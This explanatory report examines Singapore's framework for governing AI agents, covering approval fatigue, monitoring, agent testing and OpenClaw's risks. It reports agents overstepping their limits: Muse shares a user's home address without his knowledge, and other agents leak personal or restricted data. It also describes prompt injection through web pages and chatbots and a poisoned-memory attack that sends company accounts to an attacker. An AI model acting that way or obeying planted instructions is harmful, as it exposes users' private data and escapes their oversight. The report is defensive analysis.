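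Response times are of little use unless the requests are similar. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action spent about 8 seconds on each, while those who saw only the doubtful ones spent about 12 and blocked slightly fewer of the extra actions. The second group's requests were harder on average, so the times aren't really comparable. CodeBuddy's explanations could also shorten response times by making requests easier to understand, which would be a good sign. A more useful warning sign would be a reviewer who spends two seconds on a long command that colleagues take thirty seconds to read.

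A deployer can measure a reviewer's attention directly by planting errors, a method that is not among IMDA's indicators. The deployer inserts requests that it knows to be harmful and counts how many the reviewer rejects. With 20 planted errors, the perfect reviewer rejects all 20 and the careless one rejects none, so they score 100% and 0% instead of 1% and 0%. These scores don't depend on how many mistakes the agent makes.

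Anthropic used this method with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

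Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with that check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers protecting their own systems may well do better. But they would have to do several times better for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard.

A company that tried this would need to plant enough errors to estimate each reviewer's catch rate accurately, since a reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. It would also have to track how many good requests each reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors should be unmistakable, because missing a harmful request is weak evidence of inattention if experts disagree about whether it is harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers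 judged which of 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Whether anyone can watch everything

The evidence supports IMDA's admission that continuous human oversight is impractical at scale, and suggests that oversight becomes difficult well before an organisation has hundreds of agents. One developer's session can produce 50 requests. At 30 seconds each, reading 100 requests a day properly would take a developer 50 minutes.

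Asking a person to approve more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a safeguard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second looks stricter, but each routine request uses up attention that the person needs for the dangerous one.

A company could also easily misuse the admission to justify dropping approvals without replacing them, and IMDA sets no minimum that would prevent this. Some users already work without approvals. Of the 290 reports of mishandled files, 80 involved people who had set the agent to approve its own actions.

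A better response is to ask less often, about things that people will read. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, which fits IMDA's high-stakes category, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. The framework's four checkpoint cases don't include ambiguous instructions, although its sample controls do have agents ask for clarification.

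Whatever the agent does between those points then needs limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. GovTech reached a similar conclusion from experience.

### GovTech's two phases

GovTech released two coding assistants, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. After testing for common failures and attacks, it restricted who could use the assistants in the first phase, which tools the assistants could use and which systems they could affect. These restrictions match IMDA's advice on controlling a release.

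| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | GovTech's own staff | Developers in other agencies, then outside vendors and contractors |
| Tools | Built-in abilities only, with no MCP servers | Approved MCP servers, starting with the design tool Figma |
| Systems | Non-critical systems with lower levels of data access | Not stated |

During the first phase, GovTech prepared for the second by setting up central logging and monitoring, trying out a procedure for connecting to approved MCP servers from a sandbox, and having people attack the safeguards to see whether they worked. The second phase was just beginning when Version 1.5 came out.

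Developers had been approving too many commands, so GovTech later let them opt for a sandbox built into the operating system, where the agent can run some commands without asking. This replaces part of the human review with a structural control, which should confine the damage if the agent runs a bad command there.

GovTech also simplified its procedure for MCP servers. The old procedure required developers to run complex containers on their own machines. The new one uses the assistants' own sandboxes and, where available, a connection service managed by Cloudflare. People tend to work around inconvenient safeguards, so the change may have improved security as well as convenience. It also makes GovTech more dependent on its suppliers' sandboxes.

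A phased release can only reveal problems with what it includes. GovTech could not learn how its agents behave with MCP servers during the seven months without them, which is a good reason to add the servers one at a time. Rare failures also take a while to appear in a small group. If 50 developers each give an agent 10 tasks a day, a failure that affects one task in 10,000 will occur about once every 20 working days. GovTech mentions early problems, such as network configuration, but does not say how many people took part, whether the agents made any harmful mistakes, or what would have made it delay the second phase.

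Someone must also decide which systems are "low-risk". Chang Sau Sheong, GovTech's chief technology officer, has argued that governments must now classify code by risk, as they have long classified data, according to GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*. Malay Mail (June 2026) reported plans for a registry of agents, customisable rules and a set of approved AI tools for public officers.

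### Monitoring after release

IMDA advises deployers to decide first what the logs are for, such as stopping an agent in time or finding out later what went wrong. They should prioritise risky activities like database changes and payments. Logs should cover the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the model's reasoning, because a fault could lie in any of them. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

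Since nobody can read all the logs, software has to pick out what matters. The simplest alerts use fixed thresholds, such as any attempt at unauthorised access or too many calls to one tool within a minute. Statistical methods can find unusual behaviour that breaks no rule, and a second agent can monitor the first.

Setting the threshold is difficult because harmful actions are rare. Anthropic published error rates for the two stages of its automated check, a quick filter and a slower review of the actions the filter flags. If an agent took 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, those rates would produce roughly the following results.

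| | Quick filter alone | Filter plus slower review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions caught | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 850 | 40 |

If the filter's alerts went straight to a person, catching one more harmful action would mean about 800 more false alarms, and the person would probably stop reading them. The slower review leaves about 48 alerts, one in six of them real. The rates for harmful actions are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. Anthropic says the check can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

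Using one AI agent to monitor another is now typical, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). But the institute's tests of new models before release indicate that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they expected. A monitoring agent that works well today may therefore work less well on the next model.

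IMDA recommends refusal by default when the approval process fails. If an agent requests approval to delete a table at 2 a.m. and the supervisor doesn't answer, the request should be denied. The same applies if the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. Claude Code has a version of this rule. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks a person. If it is running with no one to ask, Anthropic's software ends the process. An agent halted halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, so deployers need to plan where an agent can safely stop.

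### When a supplier changes the agent

Monitoring and approval rules suit the agent a deployer tested, but that agent may have changed six months later. IMDA lists changes in the business, as well as changes to the model or its tools, as reasons for review. A coding assistant approved for an internal website may need another review when that website starts taking payments. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for a new risk assessment immediately.

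A vendor can change a coding assistant's autonomy without the deployer initiating it, as Anthropic recently did with Claude Code. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check, rather than human approval, the default for new sessions on several plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, but the company planned to extend the default to them after giving administrators notice. Under IMDA's scheme, a change in autonomy is a material change that may need a full review, even if the new setting catches more dangerous commands than the old one. Administrators can lock the approval mode for their whole organisation, so they can carry out that review before their developers stop seeing approval requests.

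## How Google and Singapore's agencies tested computer-use agents

Computer-use agents work from screenshots, clicking and typing as a person would, whereas GovTech's coding assistants work largely through typed commands, which other software can inspect before they run. For about four months from August 2025, Google, GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) tested computer-use agents on three kinds of public-sector work, according to CSA's *AI Agents* (2026). Teo thought the government would lack credibility in governing agents if it did not use them itself, and described the trial as a way to "try our own dog food".

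### Results from the three uses

The table combines results from CSA, IMDA's case study in Version 1.5, and Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*, which covers the report that Google and the agencies released in May 2026.

| Use | The agent's task | What worked | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website quality checks | Time pages and searches, and find faults | It found dead pages, filler text and wrong addresses that the testers had planted | Instructions hidden in a page could mislead it |
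| Safety testing of chatbots | Type test prompts into chatbots and record the replies | It entered prompts almost without error, in several languages and formats | It copied long replies inaccurately, and sometimes opened web addresses when told to |
| Social assistance applications | Guide an applicant through the forms | It noticed missing or inconsistent information and asked about it | It filled in personal details that the application didn't need |

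The testers had planted the website faults, so they knew what the agent should find. CSA reports that the agent found the faults, but doesn't report how often it flagged pages that were fine. If it wrongly flagged 5% of a 2,000-page website, someone would have to recheck 100 pages.

The agent typed prompts with near-perfect accuracy in the chatbot tests, but a safety test also depends on reading the replies. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in its first paragraph but answers it in the sixth, an agent that copies only the beginning would record a pass. IMDA attributes the copying errors to the agent's reliance on screenshots, and CSA suggests exploring other techniques for pages dense with information.

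The model's own content filters also interrupted the chatbot tests early on by blocking some of the harmful requests that testers send to see whether a chatbot refuses them. Loosening the filters would solve that problem but remove a protection from an agent that may encounter hostile chatbots. The testers simulated this threat with a malicious chatbot that included harmful instructions in its replies. IMDA suggests a list of permitted websites or better prompts as remedies. The list is the stronger remedy because it still works if the agent accepts the malicious instructions.

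Google develops computer-use agents, and GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reported in August 2025 that the ministry's agencies would get early access to one of them, Project Mariner. Google therefore had a reason to present the trial favourably, which makes the reported failures more convincing than the successes. The tests are about a year old and models have improved since, so the failures are more useful as a list of things to test for than as a guide to how often today's agents go wrong.

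### Why the agent gave away personal details

In the social assistance tests, the testers gave the agent more information than the application needed and checked what it left out. For example, a mother applying for help with her rent might keep her payslips, her tenancy agreement and a letter about her son's illness in one folder. If the form asks only about income and rent, the agent should not mention the illness.

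IMDA reports that the agent included unnecessary details in "a significant number of cases" but gives no rate. Fintech News Singapore adds that the agent occasionally asked a person to confirm first.

The testers had logged the agent's reasoning at each step and found two apparent causes. Sometimes the agent treated the details as relevant, and sometimes it acted as if it had to use everything it had received. An instruction to leave out anything the form doesn't ask for might correct the second mistake, but it would help less with the first, because the agent already treats the details as belonging on the form.

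IMDA suggests a more specific prompt-layer safeguard, although in the framework it generally prefers structural controls. A structural control could also work here if software passed the agent only the payslips and the tenancy agreement, so that it never received any information about the son's illness. That would work for fixed questions but less well for open questions such as "describe your circumstances", where the illness might be the reason the family can't pay. For open questions, the applicant should check the draft before the agent submits it.

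An agent that fills in the form correctly may still collect too much data. If the letter is open on the screen, the agent's screenshot captures it. Testers therefore need to check what the agent's software stores as well as what the agent submits.

### What the framework asks testers to check

IMDA suggests four things to test in an agent before deployment. The examples use the online retailer's refund agent.

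| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task execution | Does the agent complete the task accurately? | It refunds the wrong customer |
| Policy compliance | Does it follow set procedures and ask for approval when required? | It splits a S$180 refund into two payments to avoid the S$100 limit |
| Tool calling | Does it call the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order? | It pays before it looks up the order |
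| Robustness | How does it respond to errors and unusual cases? | The payment system is slow to reply, so it pays again |

An agent can pass some of these checks and fail others in the same run. The agent that splits the S$180 refund gives the customer the right amount and uses the right tool with valid inputs, so a tester can only tell that it broke the policy by checking its intermediate steps.

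Testing every step against one expected sequence would be too strict, because an agent can often do a task correctly in several ways. The refund agent, for instance, can read the customer's earlier messages before or after it finds the order. The retailer could instead test for conditions that every acceptable run must meet, for example that the lookup comes before the payment and that the total refund never exceeds the price.

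IMDA also recommends testing agents both individually and together, including how one compromised agent affects the others. For example, if one agent sorts complaints and another pays refunds, the tester could replace the first with a program that marks every complaint as valid. If the payment agent then refunds them all, it has been relying on the sorting agent's checks instead of doing its own.

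IMDA also advises testing with tools, outside connections and sandboxes that behave as they will after launch. If a simulated payment system always responds immediately, testers will never discover that the refund agent pays twice after a delay. But connecting an untested agent to the real payment system risks losing money. A simulation that sometimes delays its responses but moves no money avoids both problems.

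In the Google trial, the agent faced real chatbots, some of them in a test environment, and had to cope with usage limits and slow loading. *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, a post by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes a similar effort with its South Korean counterpart. Both institutes studied data leaks that occur during routine tasks, without an attacker, as in the social assistance forms. They used different technical setups, so each could challenge the other's approach.

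### How many runs are enough

An agent can respond differently to the same input, so a single successful run is weak evidence that it works reliably. IMDA advises running tests many times and on varied data, but doesn't specify how many runs.

Suppose the refund agent skips a required approval once in every 200 runs on average. Each run then has a 99.5% chance of avoiding this failure, so there is about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) that 50 runs will all avoid it. If they do, the retailer will probably conclude that the agent always asks for approval. The retailer needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of runs needed for that 95% chance.

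By the same calculation, after 50 runs without a failure, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%. After 600 such runs, the limit is 0.5%. If 10,000 refunds a month need approval, that rate could still mean 50 skipped approvals a month.

Someone also has to notice the failure, and a person would need 50 hours to read 600 logs at five minutes each. IMDA therefore suggests using fixed tests for structured data, such as tool calls, and a language model or a person to assess the agent's reasoning. It also wants each run assessed as a whole, because a pattern may appear only across several steps. If the checks miss one failure in five, the retailer needs about 750 runs instead of 600.

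Repeating tests helps only if the test cases include whatever causes the failure. The agent might handle ordinary complaints perfectly but fail on half of those that mix English and Malay. If such complaints make up 1% of all complaints, the overall failure rate is again one in 200. The retailer could run an English complaint 600 times and never see the problem, but with five mixed-language complaints it would see it about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). So it's usually worth thinking about what might confuse the agent before paying for more runs.

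### What Knovel found at City Developments

The property company City Developments Limited (CDL) had an internal chatbot that managers could ask about sales, leases and revenue. A supervising agent checked each user's role and passed the question to an agent for the relevant type of data. Before launch, the AI consultancy Knovel tested whether managers could get past the role check.

Knovel used seven accounts with different permissions and data from four domains (property, finance, commercial and hospitality). It logged into restricted accounts, held conversations that gradually moved towards forbidden data, and compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. A language model can invent a plausible revenue figure, so only a match with the true figure shows that data has leaked.

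AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* (2026), a longer case study than the framework's, reports the results. The chatbot generally blocked direct requests for restricted data. It also refused an indirect request at the start of a conversation, but complied when Knovel made the same request after several legitimate questions. It sometimes confirmed or corrected restricted information instead of refusing to discuss it.

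Knovel could have repeated the question in 600 new conversations and seen only refusals, because the failure occurred only when the question was worded indirectly and came after the earlier exchange.

CDL's rule was to block a request before retrieving any data if the user's role didn't cover that domain. But an AI agent had to interpret the request, and the earlier questions probably affected how it did so. A structural control would have the database check the user's permissions on every query, regardless of the agent's interpretation. CDL closed the gap, and Knovel confirmed this in a second round of tests. The case study doesn't explain how CDL closed it, which makes the fix harder for other companies to copy than the test.

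Knovel also rephrased questions to see whether the answers stayed the same. In the case study's main example of an inconsistency, the chatbot gave a property's average remaining lease as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another. The case study describes such differences as more than rounding, but 0.0177 rounds to 0.02. A clearer failure is that the chatbot sometimes answered "unknown" when the database contained a value.

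The repairs introduced a new fault. The chatbot had previously been able to explain which agents and databases it had used, but after the repairs it refused to, treating the question as outside its scope. Knovel found this fault only because it repeated tests that the chatbot had already passed, a practice called regression testing.

CDL's technical team spent about 50 hours on the exercise and Knovel about 240, including the second round. They covered roughly 1,000 interactions. Even if every interaction had tested one of the 28 combinations of seven accounts and four domains, each combination would have had about 36 tests on average, which would miss a one-in-200 failure about 83% of the time. The case study also doesn't report how many interactions failed. It provides good evidence that the fault existed, but little about how often managers would have encountered it.

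### From the January starter kit to the October one

Singapore's testing guidance began with applications that mainly produce text. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, published in January 2026, has three steps. An organisation identifies the relevant risks and sets pass marks, tests for those risks, and assesses the results. The kit covers five risks: invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Testers check the application's output first, then examine its components, particularly if the output falls short.

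Version 1.5 of the agentic framework omits fairness from its own list of tests, but partly makes up for this by referring deployers to this kit, which includes the same kind of fairness test as PDPC's 2020 framework. The kit recommends no ready-made benchmark for data leakage, because the sensitive data differs from one application to the next. Knovel had to design its own questions for the same reason.

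The Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability followed on 14 October 2026, after a spate of incidents involving agents. MDDI had announced in January that IMDA was developing such guidelines. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the test results and logs.
4. Monitor the agent continuously and retest it.

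The new kit gives monitoring and retesting more prominence than the January kit, which included them at the end of its third step. The new third step also mentions logs. According to Chee, the kit covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked.

The kit turns the framework's advice on testing into a procedure. In the CDL case, testers would first identify leaks between domains as a risk, then produce the combinations of accounts and domains. Next, they would compare the answers and examine which agents and databases the chatbot had used. They would then repeat the tests after each repair, which is how Knovel found the new fault. IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers on the kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel.

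Neither the framework nor the January kit sets a universal pass mark. IMDA argues, reasonably, that a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. But two similar companies could apply very different standards and both report that their agents had passed, so a buyer should ask for the pass mark, the number of runs and the number of failures.

An international standard could make such results easier to compare. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). The standard covers generative AI systems in general and builds on IMDA's earlier work, including the January kit.

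### Accrediting the testers

Companies that can't do this testing themselves have to hire testers, and may struggle to judge which ones are good. To help them, the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, created a scheme to accredit testing firms. Teo announced it on 18 May 2026, two days before Version 1.5 came out, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The foundation accredited the first five firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

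AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting AI testing firms. The foundation assesses a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can provide the services it advertises. Firms pay no fee, so the foundation doesn't earn money by accrediting more of them. Accreditation lasts 12 months.

Accreditation applies to the testing firm and doesn't certify that the systems it tests are safe. The foundation warns that an assessment covers only the agreed risks at one point in time, and the deployer is still responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

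It's less clear how well the scheme measures a firm's ability to test agents. The Edge Singapore reported in May that the foundation would judge firms against IMDA's existing guidelines for language-model applications, which predate the agent kit. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, said accreditation recognises specific competencies and doesn't mean a firm can test every type of system, according to AsiaOne. A company whose agent makes payments therefore has reason to check whether a tester's accreditation covers tool use and whole workflows.

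The five firms already had ties to the programme. All of them appear as testers in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium*, which lists projects from its own testing programmes. Knovel and PwC also contributed to case studies in Version 1.5, and Resaro's co-chief executive praised the framework in MDDI's launch statement. The same group therefore helps write the guidance, supplies examples of it and earns money from applying it. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, because the firms with the most testing experience are also the most useful to consult.

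A greater threat to independence is that companies usually hire the testers of their own systems. A firm that reports too many faults may lose the next contract. Some testing firms also sell other AI services. Knovel, for instance, helps organisations adopt AI, so it could test a system it had helped a client build. The foundation's published criteria don't mention conflicts of interest.

Financial auditing has dealt with similar problems for decades, and many countries restrict the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. A comparable rule here would bar a firm from testing an agent it had built or repaired, and require it to disclose its other business with the client. The tester would also need enough say over the scope to stop a client from excluding the riskiest functions. Publishing the number of failed tests would let outsiders compare testers and notice any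 that rarely found problems.

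## What users of recruitment agents and OpenClaw are told and asked to do

Even a well-tested agent makes mistakes that only its users can notice. The framework's fourth dimension, end-user responsibility, covers what deployers should tell and teach users. IMDA distinguishes people who interact with an organisation's agent, such as a customer asking for a refund, from people who use an agent in their own work, such as a developer with a coding assistant.

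People who interact with an agent mainly need information. The deployer should tell them during the interaction, rather than only in separate documentation, that they are dealing with an agent. It should also explain what the agent may do and decide, how the agent uses their data, what they should double-check, and whom to contact if the agent malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision.

People who work through an agent also need training in when not to use it, how to instruct it, and how to recognise common failures, such as getting stuck in a loop after an error.

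### What Workday and X0PA tell recruiters

Workday makes HR and finance software used by more than 11,500 organisations, and it uses AI agents in its own hiring. Its Recruiter Agent helps screen candidates, and another schedules interviews. According to IMDA, users of these agents see a notice that the tool runs on AI and supports a limited range of actions. Factsheets list what an agent can do, such as reviewing candidates against the job requirements, and what it can't do, such as making hiring or promotion decisions.

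The Recruiter Agent also explains each recommendation, including the data it considered, the main factors and any uncertainties. If it marked a candidate down for lacking a certificate, the recruiter can check whether the job requires one.

The rule against hiring decisions does not stop the agent from screening out most applicants. If 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications that the agent rates highest, the agent has in effect rejected 280 people, even though the recruiter chooses whom to hire.

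X0PA, a recruitment software company, has people approve both the shortlist and the final selection. Recruiters see a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and can override both. X0PA also trains them to recognise where its agents are likely to make mistakes, such as with unusual careers or candidates who have little recorded history. An agent might treat six years of freelance repair work as a gap in employment, and an experienced recruiter would probably question that.

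Approving the shortlist helps the other 280 applicants only if the recruiter reads some of their applications. X0PA can use recruiters' corrections to improve its agents, but recruiters won't correct an agent's mistake about an application they haven't read. IMDA's account doesn't mention how far down the ranking recruiters look or how often they override it.

### What a rejected candidate learns

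Workday's explanations go to the people using the agent. IMDA's account doesn't mention any for candidates, and its advice on users doesn't discuss job applicants. An applicant who gets an interview reminder from the scheduling agent is interacting with an agent, but an applicant whose résumé the Recruiter Agent reviews in the background may never know that agent exists.

A US lawsuit over the screening software that Workday sells to other employers shows how hard it is for applicants to tell whether AI screened them. The plaintiff alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim in the case. In November 2026, Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming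 majority of them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*).

Workday also said that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments. But if Workday is right about the outcomes, an applicant can't tell from a rejection whether AI was involved.

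Singapore has addressed a similar lack of information for chatbots. Rajah & Tann Asia's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* explains that information about them may be too technical, scattered across several documents or simplified for marketing. The July 2026 guidelines therefore recommend an "info card", which Marketing-Interactive likens to a nutrition label. The card covers what the chatbot can and can't do, how reliable it is, how it handles personal data and how to report a problem. A chatbot on a careers page might carry such a card, but applicants don't interact with software that ranks résumés.

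An employer could similarly tell applicants in the job advertisement whether software will rank them, what it will consider, and how to ask for a person to review the result. The framework's advice to name a human contact for people unhappy with a decision would cover how to ask for a review, provided the employer treats applicants as users.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a candidate who received the agent's explanation might not learn why it ranked her low, because a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested for this problem in several tasks, including a hiring task in which a model read a résumé and a job description and decided whether to interview the candidate. In that task, the study found factors that significantly changed the model's decisions but were not mentioned in its reasoning.

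In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured how a candidate's apparent gender and race affected the salaries that five language models estimated. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same, and had each model estimate a salary for every version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 2.8%. With GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

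Part of this gap came from descriptive words the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they gave both versions the same descriptors in a smaller test, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four acting as a senior HR expert. The researchers tested old models and measured salary estimates rather than rejections, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's recruitment agents.

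The method is more useful than the size of the gap. The explanation for any one candidate could list her real experience and skills and seem reasonable. The gap appears only when someone compares many matched résumés, which a deployer can do but a candidate can't.

A deployer would also have to repeat the comparison after each model update. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening changed direction between model generations and depended on the prompt. An agent's reasons are therefore useful for catching factual mistakes, such as the unnecessary certificate, but they are poor evidence that the agent treats candidates fairly.

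### Why OpenClaw is hard to deploy safely

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can draft emails, coordinate schedules and answer customers' enquiries. Someone who installs it at home is both deployer and user, with no employer to choose the safeguards. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) gives five reasons why this is difficult to do safely:

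- Immaturity: OpenClaw began as a hobby project. By late April 2026 one database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to it, including over 100 rated high and over ten rated critical.
- Broad access: by default, the agent can open any file that its user can. In a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone present.
- Data exposure: it usually relies on an outside company's model, so it may send that company private files or emails without the user realising.
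- Add-ons: users can download "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks, which often receive little vetting. One security firm's count of malicious skills on a public marketplace rose from 341 to 824 in about two weeks.
- Poisoned memory: an attacker can plant instructions that the agent stores and follows later.

Poisoned memory is difficult to detect because each instruction can look harmless on its own. An attacker might send one email instructing the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another instructing it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. If the agent stores both instructions, they remain after a restart, and a routine request for a report weeks later could lead the agent to send the company's accounts to the attacker.

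OpenClaw's developers have since fixed many faults, and Nvidia and others have released more secure versions. But a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, and that access carries risk. IMDA argues that users should accept this risk deliberately rather than because they overlooked a default setting.

The table applies IMDA's advice to an invented shop owner who uses OpenClaw to answer customers and write sales reports.

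| Dimension | IMDA's advice | What the shop owner does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess and bound the risks | Keep OpenClaw away from critical systems and sensitive data; use several narrow agents in an isolated environment | Runs one agent for messages and another for reports on a spare laptop, with no access to the bank account |
| Make humans accountable | Let it do low-risk work alone, but have software enforce approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Approves any promise of a refund before the agent can send it |
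| Use technical controls | Give it its own accounts; use trusted skills; test the limits; keep logs | Asks it to open a forbidden file and checks that it can't |
| Enable users | Train employees or give them clear guidance | Shows a new assistant what the agent can access and which actions need approval |

Some of the advice assumes the agent may defeat its own safeguards. The off switch, the logs and the limits on outgoing connections should be in a separate system that the agent can't change. The agent should also never hold real passwords. Instead, it should send requests with a placeholder, which another program replaces with the password, much as Terminal 3 keeps salaries away from its payroll agent.

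Users should also test that human approval works. If the owner asks OpenClaw to clean up a folder, it should show what it plans to delete and wait for permission. The owner should then refuse and check that it deletes nothing.

This is a lot to ask of a shop owner. IMDA reserves the strongest safeguards for companies with higher risks, but even moving the logs out of a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart takes some technical knowledge. Two weeks later, CSA issued its own warning about OpenClaw to individuals as well as organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw*.

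### The November advisory on personal agents

Three agencies then issued simpler advice for consumers in a joint notice on 6 November 2026 (CSA's *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026)). Meta had recently launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in Singapore. An advisory in July had covered generative AI tools such as chatbots and image generators, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

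AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) lists the five steps in the November advisory:

1. Limit what the agent can access.
2. Stay in control of important actions.
3. Understand how the agent and its provider use your information.
4. Watch out for scams and malicious instructions.
5. Consider how the agent affects other people.

Much of the detail is a household version of the advice to companies.

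| Subject | Advice to companies | Advice to individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Give each agent only the tools and data it needs | Connect only necessary apps, starting with something like a secondary email account; avoid banking, government and healthcare accounts |
| Approval | Set checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions | Require approval before the agent sends messages or deletes files; choose one-time approval over "always allow" |
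| Written instructions | Prefer limits that the system enforces | Use the app's permission settings; don't rely only on instructions in the chat |
| Unexpected behaviour | Test before launch, then monitor | Check the activity history; if something goes wrong, stop the agent and disconnect its accounts |
| Other people | Tell users that they are dealing with an agent | Label messages that an agent wrote or sent; consider whether friends and family would mind it seeing theirs |

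An agent with no connection to a bank account may still be able to read the one-time passwords that the bank sends by email. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* that the advisory therefore suggests receiving these passwords at a separate email address.

The preference for one-time approval is stricter than Tencent's default for shell commands, which developers can approve permanently. Asking each time gives people another chance to notice a mistake, but it exposes them to the alert fatigue that Tencent was trying to avoid.

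*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, used Muse to sell a keyboard online. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and messaged "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived late at night. Robb could have prevented this by approving every message, but he was using Muse to avoid the bargaining. A rule requiring Muse to ask before sharing his address would have interrupted him only once, provided the app could enforce it.

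### How Ant International's staff write an agent's procedure

Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a way for employees to set an agent's limits without writing code. IMDA describes the method, called HOP, which works roughly as follows:

1. An employee describes the goal in ordinary language.
2. A program called an agent builder helps to turn it into a written procedure, with steps and constraints that colleagues such as compliance officers can also read and edit.
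3. If the company has no established procedure, the builder suggests possible approaches and gives a confidence score for each.
4. Once the employee confirms the procedure, the builder converts it into code.
5. When the code runs, the workflow checks its results, for example by asking another model. It stops after a set number of failed attempts.

In IMDA's example, an employee asks whether any outgoing connections look like a reverse shell, an attack in which malicious code makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker. The employee may not know how to find one, because the code can take many forms and the connection can look normal. The builder therefore proposes a procedure that examines file names, file locations and the addresses the computer contacts.

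This lets an employee who can't read code notice a missing step. In Ant's design the check happens before the agent runs, so it also avoids interrupting people with an approval request for every action.

But a readable procedure can still be wrong. An employee who asked for help because no procedure existed may not notice that the builder's version ignores which program opened the connection. The code might also differ from the text the employee confirmed. Running the code on known attacks and harmless connections would test for both problems. IMDA reports no results from the trial.

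### When agents take over entry-level work

A written procedure also gives staff something to follow if the agent stops working, but they may have lost the skills to carry it out or never learned them. IMDA cites a study of generative AI at work on this risk but gives no figures for how quickly skills fade or how much practice maintains them, so deployers have to decide for themselves how much manual work to keep.

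The problem also affects oversight, because X0PA relies on recruiters to notice when its agents misjudge an unusual career. Recruiters learn to do that by reading many résumés, so if agents do most of the reading, new recruiters will get less practice.

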